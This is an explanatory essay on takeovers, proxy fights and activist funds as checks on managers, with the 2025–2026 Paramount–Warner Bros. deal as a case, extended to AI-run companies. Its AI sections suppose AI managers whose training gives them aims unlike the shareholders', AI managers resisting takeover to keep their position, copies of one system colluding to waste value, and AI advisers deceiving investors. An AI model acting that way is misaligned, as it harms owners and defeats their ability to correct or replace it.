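# Would takeovers still discipline managers for human owners if every bidder were run by AI?

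## How outsiders can remove a company's managers, and what changes when AI runs the companies

The market for corporate control is the competition for the right to run a company. Outsiders compete by buying its shares or winning its shareholders' votes, and the current managers compete to stay. Much of this market's importance comes from its effect on companies that never change hands, because a chief executive who knows that a badly run company may attract a buyer has a reason to run it well. Shareholders have relied on that threat because most of them have little other control over managers. If AI systems come to run large companies and the companies that bid for them, AI will both pose this threat and face it.

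### Owners who do not manage

In a small firm the owner is usually also the manager, so waste comes out of the owner's own pocket. Large listed companies work differently. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, published in 1932 by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, examined the two hundred largest corporations in the United States. Thousands of people owned the shares, while a small group of managers and directors ran the business, an arrangement known as the separation of ownership and control. Shareholders had the legal right to elect the directors, but the typical small shareholder either ignored the voting form or signed and returned it, which handed the vote to the management.

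Small shareholders do little about bad managers, mostly because acting would cost them more than they would gain. Suppose someone holds one ten-thousandth of a company and suspects that its managers waste $100 million a year. Stopping the waste would be worth $10,000 a year to that person. Finding proof, hiring lawyers and writing to the other shareholders would cost many times as much, and nearly all of the gain would go to shareholders who had done nothing. So small shareholders wait for someone else to act, or sell their shares because that is cheaper.

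These conditions let managers get away with slack, the part of a company's attainable value that they waste or divert from shareholders. If a company would be worth $10 billion under the best available management and is worth $7 billion under its present management, the slack is $3 billion. Slack may include private jets and padded payrolls, but it can also look respectable, like an acquisition that expands the company at its shareholders' expense or a failing division that nobody closes. Agency cost is a broader term that also includes what owners spend on auditors, boards and bonus schemes to limit slack. Sensible owners will tolerate some slack, because eliminating the last of it would cost more than it saved.

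Berle and Means argued that if the people who control a company are driven by the desire for personal profit, their interests differ from the owners' interests and often directly oppose them.

### Four routes to new management

An outsider who thinks a company could do better has four ways of getting its managers replaced. The details below follow American practice.

Most takeovers are negotiated mergers. A bidder approaches the target's board, the two boards agree on a price, and the target's shareholders vote on the agreement. The bidder pays with cash it already has, borrowed money or new shares of its own. Because the target's board cooperates, the bidder can examine the company's finances before committing itself. But a negotiated merger is a flawed way to discipline managers, because the people it might remove help set its terms and can bargain for their own jobs and payouts as well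 as for a good price.

A tender offer bypasses the board. The bidder offers all the shareholders a stated price for their shares, usually well above the market price, and each decides whether to sell. If enough of them sell, the bidder gains a majority and can install new directors. If the board opposes the bid, it is called hostile. A hostile bidder has to work from public information, and banks are warier of lending on that basis. The board can also fight back, most effectively with a poison pill, a device that dilutes the stake of any buyer who passes a set threshold without the board's consent. A determined hostile bidder may therefore need to replace the board before it can buy the company.

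Outsiders can use a proxy fight to remove a company's managers. The challenger nominates its own candidates for director and asks shareholders to elect them. Since 2022 each side has had to list every nominee on its voting card, so shareholders can mix the two slates, and a challenger using these rules must solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Nobody has to buy the company, so nobody pays the shareholders a premium. The challenger pays for its own campaign, but the incumbents use the company's money, so shareholders fund the incumbents' defence.

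An activist campaign usually starts more quietly, with a hedge fund buying a minority stake and pressing the board for cost cuts, asset sales, a new chief executive or a sale of the whole company. The fund must disclose its stake once it passes 5%. The board can refuse these demands, but it knows that the fund can then start a proxy fight, and many contests end in a settlement before anyone votes. The fund pays for the stake and the campaign but collects only its share of any gain. If a fund owns 5% of a company and adds $1 billion to the company's value, the fund makes $50 million before costs and the other shareholders get $950 million without paying for the campaign.

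### Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery

In practice bidders combine these routes. Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO, CNN and the Warner film studio, came out of a 2022 merger with more than $43 billion of debt, and by early 2025 its shares had lost over 60% of their value. In September 2025 David Ellison, who ran the rival studio Paramount, offered $19 a share for it. A later offer of $22 would have made Warner's chief executive, David Zaslav, co-chief executive of the combined company. Warner's board rejected these offers and another of $23.50, and put the company up for auction. In December it signed with Netflix, which agreed to pay $27.75 a share for the studios and the streaming business. Warner's shareholders would keep the cable networks as a separate company.

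Four days later, Ellison bypassed the board and took his offer directly to shareholders. On December 8, Paramount (2025) announced a tender offer for the whole company at $30 a share in cash, 139% above the early September share price of $12.54. The Ellison family and the investment firm RedBird backed the equity, and three lenders committed $54 billion of debt.

Leaving aside risk and delay, Netflix's $27.75-a-share deal was worth more to Warner's shareholders than Paramount's $30 bid if their stake in the cable networks was worth over $2.25 a share. Paramount called the board's valuation of the networks "illusory", and shareholders could not easily check it. In January 2026, Paramount sued in Delaware to make the board disclose how it had valued the Netflix package and the networks (Angelo, 2026, *Paramount fires back at Warner Bros. bid, launching proxy fight*). It also announced a proxy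 fight to elect directors who would use Warner's rights under the Netflix agreement to reconsider Paramount's bid. The board answered that the bid was inadequate and relied on too much debt. An activist firm, Ancora, also targeted Warner.

The takeover ended in a negotiated merger. Paramount raised its offer to $31, Netflix withdrew, and Paramount and Warner Bros. signed an agreement by late February, according to ABC News' *Paramount and Warner Bros are now one Hollywood giant* (2026). Shareholders approved it in April, with over 1.7 billion votes in favour and roughly 16.3 million against, according to Axios' *Warner Bros. Discovery shareholders approve Paramount Skydance deal* (2026). Regulators in Washington, Brussels and London reviewed the deal, and a group of American states sued and then settled. The deal closed on October 6, 2026, at $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including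 debt, and the combined company took the name Skydance.

Warner's shareholders got $31 a share from a bidder that had opened at $19, partly because the board kept refusing its offers and held an auction that brought in a rival. But the deal closed with $82 billion of debt (Dina, 2026, *Skydance closes Warner Bros deal and will merge its streaming apps*), and if the savings that Ellison promised lenders and investors fall short, Skydance's own shareholders will be the first to lose money.

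Zaslav and the chief financial officer left, while the head of streaming moved to a senior job at Skydance. Zaslav received $606.1 million from his shares and equity awards, according to The A.V. Club's *David Zaslav pockets $606 million as he bids buh-bye to Warner Bros* (2026). Axios reported that shareholders had voted more than four to one against the executives' pay package at the April meeting, but the vote was only advisory.

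It is hard to tell how much this takeover disciplined managers. The 139% premium partly reflects the savings Paramount expected from combining two studios, the contest with Netflix and, perhaps, Ellison's wish to run a much larger company, so it does not measure how far Zaslav fell short as a manager. Ellison's Skydance had bought Paramount only the year before. It is also unclear whether Zaslav's removal should frighten other chief executives, since Zaslav collected $606 million. But that money came from shares and options, which were worth more at a higher sale price, so Zaslav stood to gain from a good deal for the shareholders.

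### When AI systems run the companies

An AI-run company is one in which AI systems make the strategic and daily decisions, whoever owns its shares. This includes a company whose human board merely signs what the systems propose, but not one whose staff use AI for most of their work while people still choose what to build, whom to hire and what to buy. A few small businesses came close to this in 2026. No large listed company did, and AI-run bidders have never competed to buy one. Predictions about such a contest are therefore based on corporate finance, those small businesses or experiments.

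Ownership and control would still be separate, since the owners would still not make the decisions. But Berle and Means reached their conclusion by assuming that managers want personal profit, and an AI manager might not. It may have no salary or stock options, and losing its position might not matter to it as it would to a human chief executive. It could still produce slack if its training had left it with aims that differ from the shareholders', or if it were bad at the work.

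A good deal also depends on where human beings remain in the chain, and here three cases need to be kept apart.

- (a) AI runs the bidder and humans own it. Imagine the fight for Warner with AI systems in the places of Ellison and Zaslav. People would still own both companies. Warner's shareholders would still vote on the deal and receive the $31, and Paramount's would still carry the risk of the debt.
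- (b) AI also manages the funds that hold shares in the bidder and the target. Many people own shares only through funds and pensions, and the managers of those funds decide how to vote and whether to sell. With AI in that role as well, people would still be entitled to the money, but no human would need to have compared Netflix's offer with Paramount's.
- (c) No human stands behind the bidder. Its shares might belong to other AI-run companies, or to a trust with no human beneficiary. The target's human owners would be free to sell and would receive the price. After that, no person would have a claim on what the company earned.

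The question in each case is whether the threat of replacement pushes managers towards what human owners want, which for most shareholders is chiefly the value of their shares and the cash they bring in. That happens only if bidders profit most from targeting companies that serve their owners badly, rather than companies that are merely large, cheap for some other reason, or useful to the bidder. Managers must also respond by running the company better, rather than putting the effort into takeover defences.

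Even within one case, the answer may differ between the target's shareholders and the bidder's. A bid can frighten the target's managers into working harder for their shareholders while the bidder overpays at the expense of its own. In case (a), the bidder's shareholders are people who lose money when it overpays and have some power to object, but in case (c) the bidder has no human owners.

There are four main positions. The first, which goes back to the legal scholar Henry Manne in 1965, is that takeovers discipline any managers, human or AI, because bad management lowers the share price and a low price attracts a buyer. The second is that shareholder votes and activist funds matter more than bids because they can change a company's management without anyone buying the company. Critics of takeovers reply that the winning bidder is often run by managers who also seek growth, and they see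 no reason to expect AI-run bidders to be better. The fourth position is that the answer depends on whether AI managers already serve their shareholders, because if they do, a takeover has little to correct, and if they don't, an AI-run bidder is likely to have the same fault as its target.

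## The case that takeovers discipline any management, human or AI

In *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, Manne (1965) proposed that companies also merge because the right to run a company is valuable in itself. If the present managers are doing a poor job, someone who expects to do better will pay for the chance to replace them. Economists at the time mainly thought that companies merged to produce more cheaply or to charge monopoly prices. American courts worried so much about monopoly that in the 1960s they blocked a grocery merger that would have produced a market share of only 7% (McChesney, 1999, *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*).

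### From a low share price to new managers

Suppose a company's shares would be worth $90 each under competent managers. Its managers are bad, so investors expect profits to stay low and the shares trade at $60. An outsider who thinks it can fix the company offers $75. The shareholders make $15 a share by selling, and the bidder makes another $15 a share if it is right. The worse the managers are, the more a buyer can earn by fixing the company. So bidders, unlike small shareholders, have a reason to search for badly run companies.

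Manne argued that the threat of a takeover is enough to give managers a reason to raise the share price, so the greatest gains probably go to shareholders who never see a bid and are "least conscious of it". According to *The Market for Corporate Control* (1985), a chapter of the American president's annual economic report, managers' best protection is a share price that is high compared with what outsiders think the company could be worth. The number of takeovers is therefore a poor measure of the threat, since a threat that worked perfectly would leave few badly run companies to buy.

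Manne replied to Berle and Means that small shareholders, though they cannot supervise managers, can sell their shares. The possibility that they will all sell to the same buyer gives them what he called "power and protection commensurate with their interest in corporate affairs".

The argument depends on Manne's stated premise that share prices rise and fall with the quality of management. If prices followed fashion instead, bidders would pursue unfashionable companies, and managers would do better to charm investors than to cut waste. Manne knew the objection that most people who trade shares lack reliable information. *Some Observations on Henry Manne's Contributions to Financial Economics* (Lehn, 1999) reports that he replied in a footnote that "intelligence rather than ignorance" decides the price in the end. In 1965 that was largely conjecture, because economists had not yet developed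 the theory or the statistical methods for testing it.

As McChesney points out, Manne described the new managers only in general terms as more efficient, and he never explained what they would do to make a company more valuable. This makes his argument easy to extend to AI. A bidder has to believe that a company could be worth more and be able to buy control of it, and neither condition depends on whether the incumbent is a person or an AI. The deterrent effect is harder to extend, because it requires a manager that would change its behaviour to avoid being replaced.

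### How debt restrains managers who want to grow

Manne wrote about bad management in general. Twenty years later the economist Michael Jensen examined one form of it, in which managers expand the company at its shareholders' expense, and argued that takeovers were well suited to stopping it.

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, gave several reasons why managers grow companies past their best size. A larger company gives them control of more resources, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Companies also tend to reward middle managers with promotions rather than annual bonuses, so the companies have to keep growing to create new positions.

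When managers have to raise money from investors to expand, the investors look at the plan first. But some companies earn more than they can usefully invest, and their managers can spend the surplus without asking anyone. Jensen called this surplus free cash flow, the cash left after a company has funded every project worth its cost of capital. By definition, shareholders would do better to receive this cash than to have the company reinvest it. Managers would rather keep it, because paying it out leaves them with less to control and makes them more likely to have to go back to investors later.

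Managers could promise higher dividends, but a board can cut a dividend. Debt is much harder to escape, because lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court if it misses a payment. Suppose a company has free cash flow of $1 billion a year. It borrows $8 billion at 10% interest and immediately pays it to shareholders by buying back shares. The company then owes $800 million a year in interest, which leaves its managers $200 million a year to waste instead of $1 billion.

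Few managers do this voluntarily. A bidder can impose it by borrowing heavily against the target's future cash and paying the money to the target's shareholders. The company can then service its debts only by cutting projects and selling divisions. In the 1980s, even very large companies became vulnerable to such takeovers. Jensen, in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, counted seven deals worth over $1 billion each before 1980, and 63 in 1985 and 1986.

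Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and then people began to use less oil. The companies were making a great deal of money from reserves they already owned, and they kept exploring for more even though new exploration no longer paid. Jensen cites estimates that each dollar they spent on finding and developing oil in the early 1980s returned from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about, with Mobil acquiring a retailer and Exxon a maker of office equipment.

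Three large mergers followed, in which Chevron bought Gulf, Texaco bought Getty and DuPont bought Conoco, and shareholders gained more than $17 billion. Phillips and Unocal fought off their bidders, but under that pressure they bought back large blocks of shares, raised dividends and cut spending on exploration. Arco did much the same voluntarily. Shareholders in these three companies gained between 20% and 35% of their companies' market value, or $6.6 billion in total, without any change of ownership. Phillips and Unocal are good examples of Manne's point that the threat of a takeover can discipline managers even when no takeover is completed.

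The gains are changes in share prices, so they measure what investors expected from the cuts, and the companies might later have done better or worse than that. Oil was also an unusually favourable case because the industry had too much cash and needed to shrink. Jensen accepted that debt does less good in a fast-growing company with profitable projects to fund, and that too much debt raises the risk of bankruptcy.

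Jensen's reasoning applies to bidders as well. Buying another company is one more way to spend free cash flow, so companies with plenty of cash and unused borrowing power are the most likely to make bad acquisitions. Jensen called takeovers both evidence of the conflict between managers and shareholders and a solution to it. He saw a benefit even in the oil companies' failed purchases, because they moved cash to the target's shareholders that the buyers might otherwise have spent on unprofitable wells, though people who owned shares only in the buyer did not receive that cash.

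Still, Jensen has the best historical answer to the fear that takeovers will just replace one growth-seeking management with another. A bidder that borrows to buy a company has much less freedom to waste money afterwards, whatever its aims when it made the bid. Skydance's debt may have helped David Ellison build a larger company than its shareholders needed, but he now has to pay the interest before he can expand further.

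Debt would restrain an AI manager in the same way, as long as courts could enforce it. Lenders would not need to know whether the system was aiming for growth, or why. Some of the other devices Jensen admired might not work on an AI. In a leveraged buyout, in which investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money, the top managers often receive 15% to 20% of the shares so that they gain from the company's success. Shares might not motivate an AI system.

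### How much slack a bid can remove

How badly does a company have to be run before somebody bids for it? Let *I* be its value under the incumbent managers, *R* its value under the best available rival, and *c* the cost of bidding, which includes finding the target, paying banks and lawyers, and allowing for the chance that the bid fails. If the bidder can buy the shares at their present value, a bid pays only when

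*R* − *I* > *c*

Suppose a company could be worth 100 under the best management attainable. The incumbents deliver 80, and the best rival would deliver 85. If bidding costs 8, the rival would spend 8 to gain 5, so nobody bids and slack of 20 remains. If bidding costs 2, the rival takes over, raises the company's value to 85 and makes a profit of 3. Slack of 15 remains, and no later bid will remove it, because nobody else can deliver more than 85.

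The incumbents might also improve before anyone bids. When bidding costs 2, they are safe once they deliver 83, since the rival would then have only 2 to gain. When it costs 8, they are safe at 77, so these managers could let the company get slightly worse without attracting a buyer. Cheaper bidding forces incumbents closer to the rival's 85, but even free bidding would not force them past it.

Takeovers thus hold managers to the standard of the best rival, which may be well below what the owners could have had. *The Market for Corporate Control* made a similar point, that managers must show their performance is "competitive with the performance of other potential managers", but did not draw this conclusion. The test is demanding if the other potential managers are good, but if all of them would waste 15, a company that wastes 15 faces no threat of takeover.

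If no available manager has the skill to deliver more than 85, a defender of takeovers could fairly object that 85 is the attainable value and there is no slack left to remove. But slack often comes from what managers want. Five oil executives might all be able to cancel an exploration programme that loses money, yet all prefer to keep it going. Similarly, an AI system might be able to run the company at 100 but deliver 85 because its training left it preferring expansion. The owners would then be losing 15 that it could have delivered.

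### Why shareholders may refuse a good offer

The calculation so far assumes that shareholders will sell at the current value. In the first example, they sold shares for $75 that would soon be worth $90, though they had no obvious reason to. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, argued that shareholders would not sell at that price. They directly attacked Manne's mechanism, rejecting as false the claim that a widely held company run against its shareholders' interests is vulnerable to a takeover bid.

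A shareholder with a few hundred of a company's millions of shares will not affect whether a bid succeeds. If the bid fails, an offer that depends on winning control lapses, and it makes no difference whether the shareholder chose to sell. If it succeeds, those who sold have $75 a share, while those who kept their shares have $90. So it makes sense to hold on and let the others sell. But the others reason in the same way, and the bid fails at any price below $90. At $90, the shareholders take the whole improvement and the bidder loses whatever it spent on the bid. Because of this free-rider problem, no one bids, and the shareholders are left with shares worth $60.

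What can save the bid is a toehold, the stake that a bidder already owns before it makes its offer. The bidder bought those shares at the old price, so it keeps the gain on them. If its toehold is a fraction *t* of the company, a bid pays only when

*t* × (*R* − *I*) > *c*

With the company at 80 and the rival at 85, the improvement is 5. A bidder facing costs of 2 needs a toehold of more than 40% to profit. Few bidders own that much, and one that did would already be close to controlling the company. If the costs are 8, no toehold is large enough.

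The 5% disclosure rule makes large toeholds expensive. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argues in Econlib, an online economics library, that other investors bid up the price once they learn of the stake, so the bidder profits from its research only on the first 5% of the shares it buys. He thinks this discourages bidders from doing the research.

The table below shows how far a company's value must fall before a bid is profitable, if the best rival could still make the company worth 85.

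| Cost of bidding | If shareholders sell at the present value | If they hold out and the bidder has a 10% toehold | If they hold out and the bidder has a 5% toehold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | below 77 | below 5 | never |
| 2 | below 83 | below 65 | below 45 |
| 0.2 | below 84.8 | below 83 | below 81 |

When small shareholders hold out, takeovers remove only terrible managers unless bidding is very cheap. If a bid costs 2, a bidder with a 5% toehold would not bid for a company worth 46 even if it could raise the value to 85.

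Burkart and Lee (2019), in *Activism and Takeovers*, give an extreme case. An investor with 10% of a company can raise its value from nothing to 100 by spending 8. The other shareholders refuse to sell at a price that values the company below 100, so the investor gains only the 10 on its own stake, which leaves a profit of 2 after the 8 it spent.

They also show that a bidder can be worse off because it is able to make a larger improvement. Suppose the same investor could raise the company's value to 100 by spending 7, or to 200 by spending 20. Once it owned a majority, it would choose the larger improvement. Shareholders foresee this, so they will not sell for less than 200. The investor earns 20 on its toehold, spends 20, and makes no profit. It would have made 3 if it could have committed in advance to the smaller improvement.

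### Ways around the free-rider problem

Takeovers of widely held companies do happen, so the problem must be less severe in practice than in the simplest model. Grossman and Hart proposed that a company's charter should let a successful bidder withhold part of the improvement from shareholders who refused to sell, which is known as dilution. Suppose the charter allows a new owner to divert value equal to 4 from the company. If a takeover raises the company's value to 85, the remaining shares would be worth only 81, so shareholders would accept 81. The bidder pays 81 for a company worth 85 to it, spends 2 on the bid and makes a profit of 2. The old shareholders gain 1, because their shares were worth 80 before.

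But dilution would help bad bidders too. Suppose a bidder would run the company worse than the incumbents, making it worth 78, and divert the same 4. Anyone who didn't sell would be left with shares worth 74. If shareholders expect the bid to succeed, they may all rush to accept 75, even though they would be better off if everyone refused. The bidder makes a profit of 1 after its costs, and the shareholders lose 5. Courts provide some protection by stopping or amending mergers that treat minority shareholders unfairly, but the more effective that protection is, the less dilution helps solve the free-rider problem.

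*Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1986) offered a solution that needs no special charter. A shareholder with a large minority stake gains enough from any improvement to make it worth watching the managers and, if necessary, bidding for the company. Burkart and Lee point out that this model also assumes that the large shareholder knows more than the others about how much the company could improve. Small shareholders are easier to buy out when they don't know this, because they have to guess at the improvement from the fact that someone is bidding. If the true figure is higher than their guess, the bidder can profit on the shares it buys from them as well as on the stake it already owns.

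Large shareholders also matter when someone else is the bidder. Holmstrom and Nalebuff (1992), in *To The Raider Goes The Surplus?*, found that Grossman and Hart's result depends heavily on each shareholder owning one share. A fund with 15% of the company may know that the bid will fail if it refuses to sell. It cannot count on the others to make the bid succeed, so it must choose between the bidder's price of, say, 82 and the current value of 80. It sells, and the bidder keeps part of the gain.

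Even small shareholders may sell if they are unsure whether a bid will succeed. If a share will be worth 85 when the bid succeeds and 80 when it fails, a shareholder who sees a 40% chance of success expects the share to be worth 82 on average. An unconditional offer of 82 is as good to that shareholder as holding on. Bebchuk (1988) used this kind of uncertainty in *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* to show that a bid below the improved value can sometimes succeed, even if the bidder starts with no shares and cannot dilute anyone. Such a bid can also fail, so the bidder's gains from successful bids have to cover the cost of failed ones.

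The simplest way around the problem is a negotiated merger, because once the shareholders approve it, it binds even those who voted against it. But the target's board must also consent.

### What AI would change

The case for AI-run bidders is a deduction from these models, starting with the cost of bidding. Human analysts can study only a limited number of companies closely, and a bidder pays a team of bankers and lawyers to value even one. An AI system could continuously examine every listed company and estimate what each would be worth under different management. Lower costs could matter a great deal when shareholders hold out. In the table, if the cost of bidding fell from 2 to 0.2, a bidder with a 5% toehold could bid whenever the company's value was below 81, instead of having to wait for it to fall below 45.

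A fall that large is unlikely, because analysis is only part of the cost. Warner's takeover took more than a year, largely because of the auction and the regulators, and better software would not have removed the need to borrow tens of billions of dollars. Hostile bidders would also still lack inside information. Lehn points out that Manne had already noticed this handicap.

Shareholders could also use AI to value companies at low cost. If their own AI advisers estimated that a company worth 80 would be worth 85 after a takeover, they would know to hold out for 85. The bidder would then lose the profit that, in Shleifer and Vishny's model, comes from knowing more than the people it buys from. AI could therefore make bad managers easier to find but make taking over their companies less profitable.

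AI bidders might replace managers much more quickly. A human bidder has to recruit executives, and an executive who turns around one company cannot run fifty others at once, whereas copies of an AI manager could. Every badly run company would then face a rival ready to take over, and that rival would need little more than computing power to put in extra effort. This would ease the problem Burkart and Lee describe, that bidders go unpaid for the work of improving the company.

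But if the better management is a system that anyone can license, a target's board can license it too, for far less than a takeover would cost. A bidder would be needed only if the board refused. The threat of a bid could still be useful, because it would give the directors a reason to switch before a bidder replaced them.

Third, an AI manager might have no career to protect. A human chief executive may adopt a poison pill to keep a job, or demand a large payment to leave it. An AI manager might do neither, which would make takeovers cheaper and less hostile. But Manne's mechanism works mostly by making managers improve for fear of losing their position, and an AI system that did not mind being replaced would feel no such pressure. Burkart and Raff (2010), in *Performance Pay, CEO Dismissal and the Dual Role of Takeovers*, add that takeovers also motivate managers by offering successful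 ones the chance to acquire and run something larger. An AI system indifferent to its position might not respond to that either.

The threat of takeover could still deter bad management if it affected the people around the AI system. The system's supplier would not want to lose a customer, and human directors would not want to lose their seats. To avoid this, they could retrain the system, change its instructions or choose another. Otherwise takeovers would work only by replacing bad managers one company at a time, at the full cost of a bid for each. An AI manager that wanted to keep its position could be deterred, but like human managers, it would also have a reason to resist takeovers.

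### Whether cleverer managers take more

The economist Robin Hanson disputes the natural expectation that an AI manager far cleverer than a company's owners would exploit them more successfully. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) replies to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure. In that future, companies raise their profits by manipulating customers, investors rely on advisers who deceive them, and systems that seek influence gradually displace those that do not.

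Hanson treats this as an ordinary problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who is paid to do it. Agents can earn "agency rents", meaning pay above the minimum they would accept, when some of what they know and do is hidden from the principal and from other possible agents. Economists have found that many conditions make the relationship harder to manage, including hidden information, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can coordinate with one another, but they have not found that cleverer agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the rents in those models are typically modest.

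Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing more capable ministers, or when all the candidates become more capable. More capable ministers may take more for themselves, but they also produce more. Suppose better AI doubled every figure in the earlier example, so that the company could be worth 200 and its managers delivered 160. Slack would double to 40, but the shareholders would be twice as rich.

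Takeovers strengthen this argument. The young monarch cannot check a minister's accounts, but another minister can, and has a reason to if the reward is the first minister's job. Similarly, shareholders who are offered cash by an AI-run bidder do not have to understand how either system would run the company. If the offer is above the market price, those who sell are better off than they were, even if they could have got more.

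Hanson's evidence is weaker than it looks because very few of those models contain an agent that is cleverer than its principal. Those that assume perfect reasoning generally assume it of both. The models also tend to assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if it cannot see which one the agent chose. The danger with a much cleverer manager is that it will do something its owners never thought to forbid, and a model that excludes this possibility from the start cannot show that it is unlikely. The results also vary a good deal with the details of the task and what each side knows, and most of the models assume that a court will enforce the contract.

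Hanson puts the burden of argument on those who think AI agents will be radically different. He is right that intelligence alone does not make an agent disloyal. But the case of a child monarch is a better guide to the problem than most formal models, and historically some regents served their young monarchs well while others took the throne.

A monarch's best protection is a rival minister who wants the incumbent's job and is not colluding with the incumbent. How much AI-run bidders protected shareholders would depend on two of the conditions on Hanson's list: whether agents are hard to replace and whether they can coordinate. If the incumbent and all its potential rivals were copies of one system, they might all run the company at 80. A rival could then see the slack of 20 but gain nothing by bidding, even if bidding were free.

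## The case that shareholder votes and activist funds matter more than bids

Grossman and Hart worried that small shareholders would defeat a good bid by refusing to sell. But the target's board stops many hostile bids before shareholders can decide whether to sell. In the 1980s, investors bought large blocks of shares in badly performing companies and pushed them to sell assets and return cash. Companies responded by adopting takeover defences, courts upheld many of these, and hostile attempts to win control declined, according to Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2008), in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance*.

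An American board can now block almost any purchase of its company, but it can't stop shareholders from electing different directors. On this view, hostile bids are therefore a minor source of discipline today, and managers have more to fear from a fund that owns 5% or 10% of the company and can win over the other shareholders.

### How boards block hostile bids

A poison pill dilutes an unwelcome buyer's stake by giving every other shareholder the right to buy new shares cheaply.

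Suppose a company has 100 million shares trading at $60. Its poison pill lets every other shareholder buy one new share at half price for each share they own once anyone reaches 15%. A bidder buys 15 million shares for $900 million, and the other shareholders then buy 85 million new ones at $30 each. The company now has 185 million shares and an extra $2.55 billion in cash, so each share is worth about $46. The bidder's stake falls from 15% to 8% of the company and is worth $693 million. The other shareholders gain the $207 million that the bidder lost.

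Bidders almost never trigger a poison pill. The target's directors can cancel the pill at negligible cost, so a hostile bidder makes its tender offer on condition that they do. If they refuse, the bidder has to replace them, which requires winning a shareholder vote. Similarly, Paramount combined its tender offer for Warner with a proxy fight because it needed directors who were willing to deal with it.

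A staggered board slows this down. If a company has nine directors and elects three each year, a challenger that wins all three seats at one annual meeting holds only a third of the board. It must win again a year later and keep its financing in place until then. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2011), the theory behind combining the two defences is that hostile bidders lack the patience to wait 12 months or more.

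Airgas, an American distributor of industrial gases, used this combination against its rival Air Products, which offered $60 a share in cash. At the 2010 annual meeting, Airgas's shareholders elected all three of Air Products' nominees. They also approved a bylaw that moved the next meeting up to January 2011, when Air Products could have won a majority of the board. But in November the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that Airgas's directors had a right to three-year terms, which delayed the next vote until at least the following autumn, as CHEManager (2010) reported. Air Products raised its offer to $70 and asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to make the board cancel the pill.

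In *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.* (2011), the Delaware Court of Chancery let Airgas keep its takeover defences. Chancellor William Chandler ruled that directors, rather than shareholders, have the final say on whether to block a hostile bid that is too low. He accepted that the low price was a threat to shareholders, partly because most of them would probably have taken it. The defences were acceptable because Air Products could still win control of the board at a later election, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Poison Pill in Takeover Battle for Airgas* (2011). The court therefore let directors block a sale that shareholders wanted because those shareholders could still vote them out.

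Air Products withdrew its bid for Airgas. The Airgas directors seem to have been right about the price, since even the three whom Air Products had nominated thought $70 a share was too low, and the French company Air Liquide later bought Airgas for $143 a share. But directors who only wanted to keep their jobs could have used the same defences.

### An activist campaign, from first purchase to vote

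An activist hedge fund does not need the poison pill removed, because it does not try to buy the company and can keep its stake below the threshold that triggers it. The fund starts by buying shares quietly, and once it owns more than 5% and wants to influence management, it must publicly disclose its stake and intentions in a Schedule 13D. During the years covered by the main studies, it had ten days to file and could keep buying in the meantime. The deadline is now five business days.

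The fund then makes its demands, usually in private. Brav and colleagues found that funds were openly hostile in less than 30% of campaigns, and that in nearly half they only talked to management about raising the company's value. If talking fails, the fund may publish its criticisms and threaten to nominate directors.

A campaign at the mining company James River Coal went through most of these stages. In November 2005 the fund Pirate Capital disclosed a 7.9% stake, bought at about $33 a share. In February it wrote to the company, calling the senior managers "simply not up to the task" and demanding that the board consider selling the company and cancel its poison pill. A month later the board hired an investment bank to look for bidders, and the shares rose more than 10% that day to $39.77. Pirate demanded board seats through the spring and summer. In August the company gave it three, and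 Pirate dropped the proposals it had submitted for the annual meeting.

The other shareholders of James River Coal never voted on this bargain, and most campaigns end similarly. Coffee (2017), in *The Agency Costs of Activism*, describes the sceptics' complaint that activism looks like a democratic choice by the big shareholders between two plans, but the activist and the board usually settle in private. The complaint is fair, though both sides negotiate with the likely vote in mind. A board that expected to win easily would have little reason to give up three seats, unless it wanted to avoid the expense and publicity.

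If there is no settlement, the fund nominates its candidates and both sides ask for votes. Until 2022, shareholders who voted by proxy generally had to use either the company's card or the challenger's. For meetings after August 31, 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, requires a universal proxy card, which lets shareholders choose candidates from both slates. Suppose a hedge fund nominates three people for a board of ten. A pension fund that likes only one of them can now vote for that candidate and nine incumbents. This makes a seat or two easier to win. It also lets a challenger campaign against the weakest director without persuading shareholders that the whole board has failed.

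### Why the big institutions wait for an activist

The scattered owners whom Berle and Means described no longer hold most of the shares in large American companies. By 2011, institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned over 70% of the stock of the thousand largest (Gilson and Gordon, 2013, *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism*). In many of these companies, as few as two dozen institutions hold the decisive votes (Gilson and Gordon, 2019, *The Rise of Agency Capitalism and the Role of Shareholder Activists*). Two dozen professional investors can study a dispute and vote on it, which thousands of small shareholders rarely did.

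Institutional investors seldom start campaigns. Fund managers are agents too, who invest other people's money and attract more of it by outperforming rival funds. Suppose an index fund that charges clients 0.05% a year spends $2 million on a campaign that adds $100 million to the value of its shares in one company. Its fees rise by $50,000 a year, and rival funds that own the same shares do just as well without spending anything. Selling the shares or doing nothing makes more sense for the fund, even when a campaign would be better for its clients.

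Gilson and Gordon call such institutions "rationally reticent", meaning that they will respond to someone else's proposal but are unlikely to make one. Activist funds make these proposals. A typical hedge fund keeps 20% of its profits and can put much of its money into a few companies, so it has a reason to study a badly run company and pay for a campaign. The institutions then decide whether the plan is good. On this account, an activist's power comes from its ability to convince them, so it can threaten a company while owning far too little to control it. In the campaigns that Brav and colleagues studied, the median fund never owned more than about 9% of its target.

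This division of labour bears on the fear that takeovers merely replace one growth-seeking management with another. An activist fund makes its money by selling its shares after the price rises, so it gains nothing from running a larger company. It often asks the company to shrink, for example by selling a division or paying out spare cash.

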